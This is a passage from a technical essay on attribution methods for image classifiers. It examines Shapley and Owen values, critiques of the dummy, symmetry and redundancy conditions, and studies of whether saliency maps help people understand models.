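Other critics accept sharing credit but object to treating pixels as the players. In *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) argue that the dummy and symmetry axioms suit images badly. In their example, a convolutional filter still responds to a region when any one pixel is missing. They conclude that no single pixel has an effect, so the dummy axiom wrongly gives every pixel zero, although the region as a whole matters.

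The dummy axiom doesn't apply to these pixels, because it covers only pixels that add nothing to any coalition, including coalitions without their neighbours. Suppose a filter outputs 1 when at least two of three pixels are present, and 0 otherwise. Removing one pixel from the full image doesn't change the output, but when the pixels are added one at a time, the second always raises it from 0 to 1. Each pixel comes second in a third of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3. If no pixel in a region added anything to any coalition, adding them one by one would never change the output, so the region as a whole would have no effect either. The objection is a good one to occlusion, which removes pixels only from the complete image.

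They object to the symmetry axiom because two pixels in a photograph rarely contribute equally to every coalition. That is probably true, and it means the axiom seldom applies, but it doesn't show that the axiom gives wrong answers when it does apply.

Zhou and colleagues replace Shapley values with Owen values, which group the pixels into regions and average each pixel's contribution only over orders in which each region's pixels join consecutively. (Their printed formulas mistakenly use the binomial coefficient in the weights instead of its reciprocal.) For the product x₁x₂x₃, with all pixels equal to 1 and a black baseline, the Shapley values are 1/3 each. If x₁ and x₂ form one region and x₃ another, the Owen values are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, because the two regions share the credit equally.

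The Owen value still averages what a pixel adds when it joins, so a true dummy gets zero. For fixed regions and a fixed baseline, it satisfies all four axioms. It doesn't satisfy the "group dummy" axiom that Zhou and colleagues propose, which gives zero to every pixel in a region if adding the whole region never changes the output. For F = x₁ − x₂, with both pixels in one region and equal to 1, adding the region leaves the output at 0. The Owen values are 1 and −1, which is right because both pixels affect the output and only the region's total should be zero.

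The choice of regions is another assumption, like the choice of baseline. O-Shap starts from edges in the image and merges neighbouring regions for which the model gives similar scores. The regions therefore depend on the model, which can break linearity. If two prototypes have different regions, their maps might not add up to the map for the class score. Using the same regions for every prototype would avoid this.

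On a set of ImageNet photographs, O-Shap's maps overlapped with object outlines better than ordinary SHAP's did (0.34 against 0.28) but did worse when compared with bounding boxes (0.47 against 0.61). These scores measure whether a map marks the object, not whether the network used it, so a faithful map of a network that relied on the background would score badly.

A better argument for regions comes from *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which shows that attributions to single features can't describe some simple functions of correlated features, while attributions to groups can. For example, attributing 1/2 to each pixel in the product x₁x₂ suggests that removing one would leave half of the output, but it would leave nothing. Attributing 1 to the pair avoids this error. Grouping alone isn't enough, however. In tests by Tomczyk and colleagues, the contributions that SOP assigned to its groups hardly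 predicted the effects of removing them.

### Pixels that carry the same information

Redundant features raise a separate objection. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) propose four conditions for reliable explanations and state that SHAP fails the one about redundancy. That condition concerns a feature that gradually becomes redundant with another, like a temperature given in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. In the limit, merging the two features before explaining the model should give the same result as explaining the model first and then merging the attributions.

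The idea is reasonable, but their way of merging the attributions deletes the copy's attribution when it should add it to the original's. If F = x₁ + x₂, where x₂ is a copy of x₁, both inputs equal 1 and the baseline is zero, each input gets an attribution of 1. Merging the inputs gives one feature with an attribution of 2, which is the sum of the two shares, but deleting the copy's share leaves only 1. Any complete method that treats the two copies equally fails in the same way.

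Shapley values can fail even this fairer version. For the model max(x₁, x₂) × x₃, with all three inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of zero, the Shapley values are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, so the two copies, x₁ and x₂, get 1/3 together. If they are merged into one feature, the model is a product of two features, and each gets 1/2. Storing the same information twice therefore reduces its credit from 1/2 to 1/3. This weakness matters for image explanations because many neighbouring pixels in a photograph are nearly copies of one another.

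Integrated Gradients passes the fairer test wherever it is defined. Two exact copies with the same baseline brighten together, so the gradient for the merged feature is the sum of their gradients. The Owen value passes in this example if the copies belong to the same region, because the region then gets 1/2 in total. Passing this test is a much stronger reason to use regions than the argument about dummy pixels.

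Redundancy in the data is different from redundancy in the network. If the data give a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit but the network uses only the Celsius value, an explanation of that network should assign zero attribution to the Fahrenheit value, however well one predicts the other.

Sengupta and colleagues also require explanations to be stable when inputs, data or trained models change slightly. Their reliability index is 1/(1 + drift), where drift measures how much an explanation changes. A map that never changed would get a perfect score whether or not it was faithful, so the index can't substitute for faithfulness, and they don't present it as a substitute.

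### Do people understand a model better with these maps?

ProtoPFaith's diffuse maps are harder to read than ProtoPNet's. Wolf and colleagues suggest that every explanation method probably trades off readability against transparency, but the axioms don't require this trade-off. In the nine-pixel network, for example, the exact Shapley map marks a single pixel. Exact attributions are diffuse when a network draws on many pixels, so a network that uses fewer can have maps that are both accurate and readable.

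Wolf and colleagues didn't test their maps on people, but other researchers have tested many kinds of saliency map this way. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 such studies. Maps sometimes improved people's performance, but studies often found no effect and some found harm. Automated measures of a map's fidelity to the model typically did not predict how much the map helped people.

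Satisfying the axioms gave no clear advantage. In one study, participants judged whether a classifier relied on an artefact in the data. Grad-CAM, which violates all four axioms, helped them, while those who saw Integrated Gradients performed at chance. Of the 38 studies in the review that used more than one version of a saliency map, 18 found some difference in performance between versions and 9 found none. Deliberately distorted maps often did little harm to performance, which suggests that people in those tasks made little use of the maps' details.

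Such results don't show that Grad-CAM is more faithful. Integrated Gradients often produces scattered dots, and people may miss a pattern in the attributions. Adding up the attributions within each region would give a coarser map without losing completeness or linearity, and a region made only of dummy pixels would still get zero. Detailed maps can also help some users. In a study of bone fractures, the more experienced radiologists were more accurate with them than with coarse maps.

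How much a heat map helps people seems to depend more on the task than on the method. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested attribution methods on 1,150 people in three scenarios and found that the methods' usefulness varied widely. According to Müller, the maps helped people detect a bias and learn how a network told similar leaves apart, but didn't help them understand why a network confused similar classes. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw LRP maps predicted a network's answers correctly only 60.7% of the time, and less than half the time when the network was wrong.

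A plausible map can also make people trust a model too much. Müller describes several studies in which maps led people to agree with wrong predictions, and one in which physicians diagnosed disease in healthy patients. ProtoPNet's heat maps carry this risk when they mark a bird's head but the score depends on something else.

A saliency map shows where a network found its evidence but not what it found there. Müller reports that explanations showing both, for instance by adding similar training images, helped people more than standard saliency maps did in every study that compared them. Prototype networks have an advantage here because ProtoPNet was designed to show both. ProtoPFaith omits the cropped pictures, so it loses part of the combination that seems to help people most.
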